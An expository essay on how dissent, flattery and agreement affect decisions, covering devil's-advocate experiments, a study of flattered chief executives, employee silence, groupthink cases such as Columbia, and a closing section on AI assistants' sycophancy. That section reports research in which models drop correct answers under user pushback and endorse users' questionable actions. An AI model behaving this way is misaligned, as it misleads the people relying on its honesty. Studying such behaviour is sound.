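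Disagreement also made members more partisan, in that a larger share of the facts they mentioned supported their own candidates. In the 2006 experiment, by contrast, members who disagreed were less one-sided in the facts they repeated. Klocke suggests that people with weak preferences respond to dissent by looking at the evidence again, while people with firm preferences respond by arguing. As the example of the partisan committee shows, a group can still get a balanced picture from one-sided speakers if they are on different sides.

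### Real dissenters and appointed ones

A manager whose staff all agree can appoint a devil's advocate, but she cannot create authentic dissent. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared the two by the number and quality of solutions that people produced. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known not to believe it, and one whose opinion was unknown. An authentic dissenter stimulated better results than any of the three.

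The devil's advocate who believed his assigned position is the most revealing of the three, because he held the same opinion as an authentic dissenter but was evidently less effective. Perhaps listeners can treat anything said in an assigned role as a performance and don't feel they have to answer it. Nemeth and colleagues report that in an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more arguments for their original view. A manager who appoints one could therefore become more confident in her plan without improving it.

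Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis is more favourable to assigned criticism. It covers devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a procedure in which someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite it as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. Individual experiments had been harder to interpret. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for instance, describes earlier results on the two techniques as conflicting.

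Schwenk's conclusion and Nemeth's are compatible, because assigned criticism can be better than none and still worse than authentic dissent. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry did better than an "expert-based" approach without conflict, in which staff experts analyse the problem and propose a plan for the decision-maker to work from. Nemeth and colleagues instead compared the devil's advocate with a real dissenter.

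It is less clear why assigned criticism helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a formal debate also gives a group a more structured way of working, which may produce some of the benefit. They also warn that a person who is merely exposed to a different opinion may not react like a member of a group that has to reach a decision through argument. They class the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues as a study of individuals' reactions, so it may not predict how a committee would respond to an appointed critic.

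Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied both kinds of dissent in real groups. Participants first said how they would divide money between two alternatives. The experimenters then put them in groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed, and told some groups to appoint a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation of commitment fell in groups that had both disagreeing members and a devil's advocate. The appointed critic may have made it easier for members with real doubts to speak, much as Asch's dissenter did. If so, a devil's advocate would help most where people have unspoken objections and least where everyone really agrees. Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the groups behaved rationally, since giving up on a failing project sooner is not always better.

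Authentic dissent has a practical drawback too. To put people who disagree on a committee, a manager must know their opinions in advance and be free to choose the members. She might be able to do this when appointing a panel to hire one pilot, but a board stays together for years and decides on many things, so its members can't be chosen for their disagreement on each one. Klocke lists several methods that don't need a dissenter and have improved decisions in hidden profiles. In one, groups first discussed a proposal that nearly everyone disliked, to get them used to criticising. In another, groups had to rank all the options instead of naming the best one, so they had to say something about each.

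### What dissent costs

In the pilot experiment, groups in which everyone was wrong but disagreed talked for about ten minutes longer than groups that agreed. At the observed success rates, it would take about five such meetings to gain one extra correct decision, adding nearly three hours of the members' combined time. That would be worthwhile for an airline hiring a pilot, but not for a minor decision such as where to have lunch.

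Dissent can also make a person less liked or respected. In a well-known experiment that Stanley Schachter published in 1951, members of discussion clubs were less fond of a planted member who kept disagreeing than of planted members who agreed or came to agree. Klocke cites studies in which people rated group members as less competent even for only mentioning information that nobody else had. Asch's participants, by contrast, generally felt warmly towards the one other person who disagreed with the majority, presumably because he was on their side. A dissenter may therefore have grateful supporters in the group who never say so.

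Groups that disagree may also become less cohesive. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that conflict can lead people to withdraw from the task or the group. Klocke cites field research in which dissent improved decisions only when members trusted one another. The students in the pilot experiment worked together for under two hours, so they had little to lose by falling out.

Meta-analyses of conflict in work groups separate disagreement about the task from personal friction. In 2003 Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart found that both were associated with poorer performance. Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, who pooled 116 studies in 2012, also found that groups with more personal friction did worse, but found no strong negative link between task disagreement and performance. Task disagreement looked more favourable in studies where it came with little personal friction, and in those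 that measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance. Most of this evidence is correlational, and poor performance may itself lead to conflict.

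## Field studies of executives, boards and employees

A short laboratory experiment cannot reproduce the years of praise that chief executives can hear from people whose judgement they respect. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) followed American chief executives from 2001 to 2007 to test whether those who received the most flattery later made worse decisions.

### Measuring flattery from both sides

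In January 2001, Park and colleagues sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 public companies, chosen at random from those with sales above $100 million. They left out anyone who had held the job for less than a year, and received 572 replies (42%). They also wrote to 7,683 people in a position to flatter these executives, of whom 3,135 replied (41%). These were outside directors (board members who don't work for the company) and senior managers the executive had recently been in contact with. Only a small share were the executive's own subordinates, and the results held without them. The study therefore mostly concerns praise from peers, who may hope for a recommendation to another board, rather than from subordinates.

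The colleagues answered six questions about the past twelve months. On average, they said they had complimented the chief executive 3.64 times in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue. They said they had expressed agreement on a strategic issue without completely sharing the executive's opinion an average of 3.31 times. In an earlier interview, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch. The manager had not mentioned that the whole industry was improving at the time, which may have been the main reason for the recovery.

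The chief executives separately reported how often particular colleagues had complimented them. Their answers agreed closely with the colleagues' own, with an average weighted kappa of 0.84, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This supports the reported amount of praise, though the agreement is surprisingly high for two people's memories of a whole year. But the executives couldn't know which compliments were exaggerated, so the evidence of insincerity comes from the colleagues alone. The results were also the same when Park's team used the executives' counts, so the effect may come from frequent praise in general and not only from flattery.

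To measure overconfidence, Park and colleagues asked the executives to compare their strategic judgement and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a six-point scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". The executives' own colleagues rated them on the same scale, and the overconfidence score was the difference between the two ratings. An executive who gives herself a 5 when her colleagues give her 3.5 on average therefore scores 1.5. An executive who really is better than her colleagues realise will also look overconfident on this measure. However, flattery went with higher self-ratings, while colleagues rated flattered executives about as highly as other executives.

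### From status to dismissal

Park and colleagues then measured strategic change over the two years after the survey, using shifts in a firm's debt, its product range, and its spending on advertising, research, equipment and overheads. They compared each firm's profits and share price with those of its industry before this period and two years after it. They then recorded dismissals over the following two years. They excluded executives who had left within three years of the survey or for whom too few directors had responded, which left 451.

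Their results table gives a *t* value for each link, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, so multiplying *t* by the standard error gives the estimate. Most variables have a standard deviation close to 1, but for strategic change it is about 1.5.

| Link | Simple correlation | *t* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher social status → more flattery | 0.31 | 5.2 | 0.24 |
| More flattery → more inflated self-assessment | 0.24 | 9.5 | 0.46 |
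| More inflated self-assessment → strategic change | −0.26 | −4.4 | −0.39 |
| Extra effect of inflated self-assessment for each unit by which performance is lower | Not reported | −9.0 | −0.64 |
| More strategic change → better later performance | Not reported | 4.9 | 0.28 |
| Worse later performance → dismissal | Not reported | 5.6 | 0.72 |

Social status here means board seats, degrees from elite universities and membership of exclusive clubs. High-status executives received more flattery, especially from low-status colleagues.

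The estimated link from flattery to self-assessment looks too large. A correlation of 0.24 among 451 people would normally give a *t* of about 5 and an estimate of about 0.24, both roughly half the values in the table. Park and colleagues estimated several links together, which can shift individual estimates, but the simple correlation is a safer guide. It implies that differences in flattery account for about 6% of the variation in inflated self-assessment.

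Poor results normally prompt some strategic change, but overconfident executives changed strategy less as their firms' performance fell. For an executive with an average score for inflated self-assessment, a one-unit fall in performance went with a rise of about 0.15 in strategic change. For an executive who scored one unit higher, the same fall went with a drop of about 0.48, or a third of a standard deviation.

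This looks like escalation of commitment, but the measure counts how much a firm changed, not whether the change was wise. Firms that changed more did perform better later, which suggests that the change was often useful. The direct association between flattery and later firm performance was modest, with a correlation of −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

### The 64% figure

In the study's best-known result, Park and colleagues report that an increase in flattery of one standard deviation above the average raises a chief executive's risk of dismissal by 64%. The figure applies only to firms whose performance was at least one standard deviation below average, which would be about one firm in six if performance follows a bell curve. Kellogg School of Management (2012) kept this condition in its press release and wrote "as much as 64 percent". Social Science Space reprinted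 a summary that left the condition out and applied the figure to chief executives in general.

The 64% is also a relative increase, so if boards would otherwise have dismissed 5% of executives at such firms, they would dismiss about 8%. The researchers excluded everyone who left within three years, so the figure does not cover executives whom boards dismissed quickly, although those who left early had received about as much flattery as the rest.

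The 64% figure is hard to reconcile with the results table. The dismissal measure combines directors' answers about whether a departure was forced with a coding of press reports. On that scale, the estimated effect of flattery through the whole chain is about 0.10 (*t* = 2.24). In a standard model of a yes-or-no outcome, an effect of 0.10 would raise the odds by about 11%. Park and colleagues do not show how they derived 64% from their estimates, so the direction of this result is more credible than its size.

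### Does flattery cause the harm?

Confident leaders might attract flattery rather than become confident because of it. Park and colleagues had self-ratings from two consecutive years for 313 of the executives, and the results stayed much the same when they controlled for the earlier ratings. They also controlled for narcissism and a need for deference, either of which could attract flatterers and make an executive stubborn. High-status executives were no more likely than others to seek out low-status colleagues or appoint them to their boards, so they do not seem to have deliberately surrounded themselves with flatterers.

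These checks make the reverse explanation less likely but cannot rule it out. The executives rated themselves in the same survey that asked about the past year's flattery. An admired merger, for example, could have raised both an executive's opinion of herself and the number of compliments she received. The time lags are more useful for the later links, because a failure to change strategy between 2001 and 2003 cannot have caused flattery in 2000. But an executive who had built a career on one strategy might be praised for it and also refuse to give it up, and researchers could not tell from the time lag that the praise had made no difference.

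The correlations also suggest that most of the association between flattery and less strategic change has a source other than inflated self-assessment. If flattery discouraged change only by inflating self-assessment, its correlation with strategic change should be about 0.24 × −0.26, or −0.06. The actual figure is −0.29, and it is still about −0.24 after allowing for self-assessment. The calculation is rough because it mixes successful and failing firms. Flattery may work in a way that the self-ratings did not capture, or some other factor may lead to both flattery and little change.

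Flattered executives reportedly heard about as much bad news as anyone else. Park and co-authors asked executives and their colleagues how often the colleagues had passed on negative information about results, competitors, the execution of the strategy and other people's opinions of the leadership. If these reports are accurate, the flattered executives had the facts they needed but drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps because colleagues had encouraged them to blame the market. In the models of yes-men, by contrast, the harm comes from withheld or distorted information. Executives who more often sought strategic advice from people who were not their friends, or who had a different professional background, changed strategy more.

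Two other results fit the causal explanation. Among the weaker firms, flattery had a stronger link with inaction when flatterers used subtler methods, such as presenting a compliment as a request for advice. Favourable press coverage, which might also inflate an executive's confidence, had no significant link with strategic change once the researchers controlled for flattery. They suggest that executives respect their peers' opinions more than journalists'.

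Chief Executive's *CEOs Beware* reports on a study of 3,895 relationships between chief executives and their managers, in which managers who flattered the boss more were also more likely to criticise him or her to journalists. The bad publicity could lead to an executive's dismissal even if the flattery had not affected her judgement. It would also mean that her managers had criticisms that they shared with journalists but not with her.

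Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study, though other researchers have tested one of its links. Marc Kowalzick and Moritz Appels examined about 1,200 chief executives of firms in a Standard and Poor's index (Workplace Insight, 2022). They concluded that more hubristic executives keep more closely to their firm's existing course (University of Mannheim, *Hubristic CEOs Avoid Change in Firms’ Overarching Trajectories*). This supports the link between overconfidence and inaction, but the study did not measure flattery. The next link, to firm performance, is less secure. Kowalzick (2023) writes in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* that the effects of executives' overconfidence on performance remain largely unclear, and cites scholars who think it may sometimes be beneficial.

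### What employees keep to themselves

Chief executives' peers can usually be frank at little risk, whereas employees depend on the person they would have to criticise. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people about problems at work that they had or had not raised with their superiors. According to the website Psych Safety, they were part-time MBA students at an urban university who worked full-time in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

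The 85% is the share of interviewees who had kept quiet about a problem at least once, so it does not show how often they did so or what share of problems they left unmentioned. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, they had been in their current jobs for four years on average, which gave most of them plenty of time for one such occasion. The interviewees were also few, and as part-time MBA students they may worry about their careers more than most employees do.

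The topic they most often avoided was the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5% had kept to themselves. Park and colleagues' directors and managers admitted to exaggerating on the same subject. A boss may therefore hear promptly about a lost customer but never hear that her staff think she caused the loss.

Milliken and colleagues report that the reason interviewees gave most often for staying silent was fear that others would see them negatively and that this would damage relationships they valued. According to an article excerpted by NYU Stern (2015), the third most common reason was a belief that speaking up would change nothing. A manager can reassure an employee who fears her reaction, but one who thinks that complaints have no effect will want to see her act on one.

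Elizabeth Morrison and Kelly See later studied employees' silence with Caitlin Pan. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes their laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. They concluded that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. See had also led the experiments in which powerful people took less advice. Together, the two lines of research suggest that when the difference in power is large, subordinates say less and their superior gives less weight to what they do say.

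Employees may also keep quiet without having had any bad experience with their boss. James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, identified five beliefs that people bring to work:

- A boss will take criticism of a procedure personally if she helped to create it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Going over the boss's head is disloyal.
- Contradicting the boss in public embarrasses her.
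- Speaking up damages a career.

These beliefs helped to predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other characteristics of employees and their workplaces. A new manager's staff can therefore stay silent because of what they learned from an earlier boss, a parent or a teacher. The second belief is particularly harmful to decisions, since people often notice that something is wrong long before they can prove it or know how to fix it.

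### Does speaking up improve results?

Silence harms a decision only if the missing information was useful and somebody would have acted on it. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert and colleagues (2013) examined this in nine North American credit unions, with data from 801 employees and their managers in 93 units. Units were more effective when more people took their ideas and concerns to the unit's leader, who could act on them, and less effective when employees voiced more of these to co-workers with little power to change anything. A single figure for the link between speaking up and performance would therefore mean little, because the link's direction depends on whom employees speak to.

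The researchers measured how much people spoke up before they measured effectiveness, but something else may still have caused the differences in effectiveness. Employees in a badly run unit have more to complain about and may already have given up on the leader. In that case, complaints among co-workers would be a result of poor performance rather than its cause.

The effect also depends on what people say. In *The Content of the Message Matters*, Alex Ning Li and colleagues (2017) studied 88 production teams and distinguished suggestions for improvement from warnings about harmful practices. Teams that made more suggestions later had larger productivity gains, apparently because they innovated more. More warnings were followed by larger gains in safety, apparently because team members monitored one another's work more closely. A firm that measured only output could therefore miss the benefit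 of warnings.

Recorded errors are an even more misleading measure. In the 1990s Edmondson compared drug errors across hospital units and expected well-led teams to make fewer. She found more recorded errors in those units. She thought this was because nurses there were more willing to report mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them. If so, ranking units by recorded errors would have favoured those where staff hid their mistakes.

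## Government and engineering failures as case evidence

After a failed invasion or a lost spacecraft, historians and official investigators can trace a single warning through memos, minutes and testimony. The psychologist Irving Janis used such records in his early 1970s book *Groupthink* to explain how President Kennedy and a group of very able advisers approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961 a brigade of Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it within three days.

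### Janis's theory

Janis used "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising their options realistically. He thought they do this mainly to keep up one another's confidence when they share responsibility for a hard decision. Fear of punishment plays little part, because members judge the group's ideas leniently even in their own thinking.

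Esser (1998) recounts in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* that Janis first named four conditions that make groupthink likely: a cohesive group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes his own preference, and no methodical procedure for deciding. He later added similar ideologies among members, high stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem. The theory also lists eight symptoms, which Janis illustrated mostly with examples from the Bay of Pigs and President Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War.

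| Symptom | One of Janis's examples |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers thought they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan leaked |
| Rationalisation | Some of Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to talks, and that four more would do it if six did not |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator Fulbright spoke against the invasion, and Kennedy went on to the next item without asking for reactions |
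| Stereotypes of the enemy | Kennedy's advisers believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force |
| Pressure on doubters | Johnson greeted one adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger objected to the invasion in a memorandum but said little at the meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held very different assumptions about the plan and did not find out |
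| "Mindguards" | Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

Janis predicted that such a group would consider few options, fail to re-examine its first choice when drawbacks emerged, and never reconsider the options it had rejected. It would also neglect experts in its own organisation, prefer facts that supported its plan, and fail to prepare for setbacks.

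In October 1962 largely the same advisers had to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba, and settled on a naval blockade. Janis credits changes Kennedy made in how the group worked. Janis based many of his recommendations on this case and the planning of the Marshall Plan: every member should act as a critic, the leader should keep his preference to himself at the start, subgroups should meet separately, and the group should hold a last meeting for remaining doubts.

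The Bay of Pigs invasion and the Cuban missile crisis make an attractive comparison because nearly the same people were involved in both. But Janis could not separate the effect of the group's new procedures from the effect of having seen the invasion fail 18 months earlier. Clark McCauley's 1989 reanalysis, which Esser describes, divides the missile crisis into two decisions. The group first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and then carefully discussed what form it should take.

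### Newer records and laboratory tests

In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had become available since Janis wrote. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, above all the risk of losses and damage to their reputations, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had argued. If Kramer is right, a franker discussion of the landing might have changed little, since Kennedy could have accepted that it was risky and still thought cancelling it was politically worse.

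Gleijeses (1995), who also used declassified documents and interviewed participants, blamed a misunderstanding between the CIA and the White House, each of which wrongly assumed that the other understood the plan in the same way. Blunt questions about what each side expected if the landing went wrong might well have exposed this. Schlesinger's silence is well documented, and he later reproached himself for it, but the records cannot show that Kennedy would have listened to him.

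Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found weak or no support for the predicted effects of cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition for groupthink. In one study, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more. A meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions.

The prediction about leaders was better supported. Groups with directive leaders generally mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, groups tended to accept the solution that a directive leader announced early, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. Judging by their acceptance, such a leader would have overestimated her support. Some evidence also supported the value of methodical procedures.

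No experiment tested the whole theory, and Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject it. The symptoms are hard to measure, partly because several are private beliefs. The experiments better support the narrower claim that a leader who states her preference early learns less from the discussion.

### Withheld doubts and shared mistakes

McCauley also asked whether the members of each group had privately accepted its decision. He judged that some had merely complied in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam cases, but that members believed what they said in the other four cases he classed as groupthink, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor. A leader can uncover withheld doubts by asking people separately. But if everyone sincerely makes the same mistake, there are no doubts to uncover, and the group needs new evidence or someone who starts from different assumptions.

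The loss of the space shuttle Columbia involved both government and engineering failures. A case study by NASA (2011) describes how, 81.7 seconds after launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Before Columbia's last flight, NASA managers already shared the mistaken belief that foam loss was not a danger to the shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), the shuttle's designers had considered foam loss dangerous, and the original requirements ruled it out. But shuttles kept losing foam and landing safely. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank damaged a booster rocket on another flight. At a review that month, managers saw a slide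 with the claim that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue, and they agreed to keep flying before anyone had established the cause.

NASA's safety office told the same review that there was a 99% chance of no further loss from that area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found errors in this figure. The calculation treated the tank's two foam ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although only the left one had ever been seen to do so, and it left out three earlier losses. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each is 1 in 122, which would give about 99%. The Board counted seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. Each safe landing showed only that no foam had yet hit a vulnerable spot hard enough to cause a disaster, but it had looked like evidence that foam was harmless. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*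 (2006) explains that the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance "the normalization of deviance".

Some engineers, however, had doubts during the flight. After launch film confirmed the strike, Bob Page, chair of the group analysing it, asked a manager to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit. This was the first of three such requests, according to the Board's account on Spaceflight Now, and the Board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The New York Times (2003) reported that NASA officially withdrew one request and that an official at headquarters turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said she never learned of the requests.

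The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers assessing the damage had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers did not know that foam had broken the wing, and they wanted pictures to find out. Managers already shared the mistaken belief that foam was harmless, so they saw no need for pictures and found the engineers' doubts easier to dismiss. One engineer drafted an email objecting strongly to the decision not to seek pictures, but did not send it.

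The Board blamed NASA's management practices as much as the foam. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, told senators that signals had gone missing both up and down the hierarchy and that no one person was responsible. CBS News reported that Senator John McCain objected that machines had not made the decisions.

### Intelligence on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, with some dissent, that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on the error in 2005.

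One disputed piece of evidence was a set of aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The agencies' joint estimate recorded this dissent, but the majority view prevailed.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on a defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American officers could not question directly. Some CIA officers suspected that he was unreliable, but their doubts did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003.

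The commission blamed poor intelligence collection, analysts who assumed Iraq had weapons instead of testing whether it did, and a failure to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, though it thought the environment they worked in had discouraged scepticism. It had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

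Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had deceived inspectors before, so the premise that it still had banned weapons was not foolish. Analysts argued about aluminium tubes and informants, but hardly anyone seems to have asked whether Iraq might have given up its weapons altogether. On that central question, the failure looks more like an honest mistake that analysts shared than a case of people hiding what they thought.

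### How often does agreement precede success?

Janis and the official investigators examined these decisions mostly because they had ended badly. Suppose a historian studies 40 failed decisions and finds that the advisers had agreed in 32 of them. The historian cannot tell from this whether agreement is dangerous without also studying how often advisers agreed before successful decisions. The table includes 160 hypothetical successful decisions.

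| Successes in which advisers agreed | Failure rate when they agreed | Failure rate when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 160 | 33% | 8% |
| 128 of 160 | 20% | 20% |
| 152 of 160 | 17% | 50% |

The 32 failures are compatible with agreement being harmful, irrelevant or a good sign. Shuttle managers agreed to launch all 113 missions through Columbia's last, and 111 landed safely. No one could have predicted from their agreement alone which flight would fail, though the managers were still wrong to trust past landings.

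Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten decisions with an ideal pattern of groupthink in a 1992 study that Esser considers the most rigorous of its kind. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit the pattern. McCauley judged that the first decision in the Cuban missile crisis did fit it, although the crisis ended well.

Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth came closer to a fair test in 1987. They scored 19 international crises, from 1947 to 1973, for defects in how American presidents and their advisers made decisions. Crises with more defects tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and to increase international conflict. This supports Janis's claim that poor procedure leads to poor results, but it does not show that a wish for agreement caused the poor procedure. Historians who know that a decision failed may also describe the discussion that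 led to it less kindly.

### Forty years of presidential meetings

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues made a much larger comparison that did not start from famous failures. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, which they divided into 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people. They estimated how hawkish (inclined to favour force) each person was by matching biographical details with a survey of foreign-policy elites. They then coded 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual (from threats to the use of force) and 248 were cooperative.

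In a sample of 258 meetings, 64% included some disagreement, and about a third of these presidents' contributions asked for information or advice. Some of the questions may have been for show, and the records leave out people whom a president kept away. Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

More hawkish advisers were also linked to more conflictual decisions. Jost and colleagues weighted each adviser's hawkishness by how much he or she spoke. The predicted number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the least hawkish group of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, though eight presidents are too few to rule one out.

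Jost and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared meetings within the same administration, and hawkishness varied far more within administrations than between them. Both findings make it less likely that advisers' views simply reflected those of the president who chose them. They also controlled for the topics discussed, in case presidents invited hawks when they already meant to act. These checks make it more plausible that advisers influenced decisions, but they don't prove it as random assignment would.

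Jost and colleagues argue that advisers' outlooks affect both what they recommend and what information reaches a leader. They mention advisers to George W. Bush who were convinced that Iraq possessed banned weapons and told intelligence officers to look for signs of them. A leader can therefore hear plenty of frank advice and still get a one-sided picture if most advisers start from the same assumption.

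The study measured how conflictual the decisions were. Because a threat can be wise and a concession foolish, the results do not show whether presidents decided better after hearing disagreement. To find out, researchers would have to judge how the decisions turned out, ideally without knowing what anyone had said in the meetings, and compare decisions that followed disagreement with those that did not.

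## How often AI assistants agree with their users, and why

Researchers disagree about how often AI assistants flatter their users. Published rates of sycophancy range from under 10% of conversations to nearly 90% of replies, largely because researchers count different things.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose the cook asks an assistant how many lunches she must sell each month to cover a rent of 4,500 euros if she makes 9 euros on each. It correctly answers 500. She objects that this can't be right, and it apologises and gives another number. Researchers test for this by objecting to correct answers and counting how many the assistant abandons. They can also include a mistaken belief in the question ("I think it's about 300") and see whether the assistant repeats it. Or they can describe something the user has done, such as leaving her old employer without notice, and see whether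 the assistant approves. This kind of approval is called social sycophancy, which goes beyond agreeing with factual claims to affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three published tests of sycophancy, which show how much the details of measurement matter. In the first, they asked 1,000 questions about mathematics and medicine, then contradicted the answers with increasing force, ending with a citation. They counted only changes from right to wrong, because an assistant should drop a wrong answer when a user corrects it. In the second, the user described her background and opinions, then asked the assistant to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. An assistant that ignored her opinions would agree with her about half the time, so only a rate well above 50% suggests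 sycophancy. The third test scored replies to requests for personal advice.

A count of changed answers can also mislead, because an assistant may keep its answer and still have given the user's remark a lot of weight. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, therefore separated the two. They read off the probabilities that a model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question and calculated

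lead = log *p*(model's own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it.

A model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the suggestion is strong enough to overcome the model's initial preference for its own answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the right answer. The user suggests the wrong one, and the odds fall to 1.25 to 1. The model keeps its answer, so a simple count of switched answers would record no sycophancy, even though the suggestion cut the odds by a factor of 6.4. If a less certain model started at 2 to 1, the same reduction would leave the odds at about 0.3 to 1, and it would switch.

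Giving some weight to a user's opinion can be reasonable, since the user may know something relevant. But Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected and named another answer, most of the fully trained models abandoned answers they had been confident in about as often as answers they had been less sure of. An adviser weighing the evidence would need more of it to abandon an answer he was confident in.

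### Endorsing what users have done

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured social sycophancy by giving 11 models 11,587 prompts. The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts. The other 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. In every selected post, readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

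For the advice and the harmful acts, another model (GPT-4o) sorted the replies into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, those that explicitly disapproved of it, and the rest. Cheng and colleagues then calculated

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies).

Their best-known result is that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". In an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) under the same title, the models' average endorsement rate on requests for advice was 87%, compared with 39% for humans. The gap is about 48 percentage points, and the models' rate was more than twice the humans'. The 49% therefore cannot be a relative increase, which would put the models' rate at only about 58%.

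However, the rate leaves out most replies because they neither explicitly endorsed nor explicitly disapproved. The same counts give a breakdown of all the replies to requests for advice.

| Who replied | Endorsed | Disapproved | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
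| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

On average, the models endorsed actions twice as often as humans did and disapproved about a sixth as often. Mistral-7B endorsed slightly fewer actions than humans, but its endorsement rate was still 77% because it hardly ever objected. For users of these models, the main difference was the lack of criticism rather than the extra praise. The "neither" column is the least certain part of the table. Two people who checked a sample of the classifications agreed with each other 84% of the time on whether a reply endorsed or disapproved, but only 49% of the time when they also had to separate implicit endorsement from neutral replies.

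When the models took an explicit position on statements of harmful acts, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Cheng and colleagues took these single-sentence statements from an advice forum without their context, and the acts range from forging a supervisor's signature to throwing away a cake in anger. The models usually took no explicit position, so outright endorsements made up only about 10% of all replies. The models approved of some conduct they should have questioned, but Cheng and colleagues give no human rate for these statements, so the results don't show whether models approve more often than people would.

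### Are Reddit's verdicts a fair standard?

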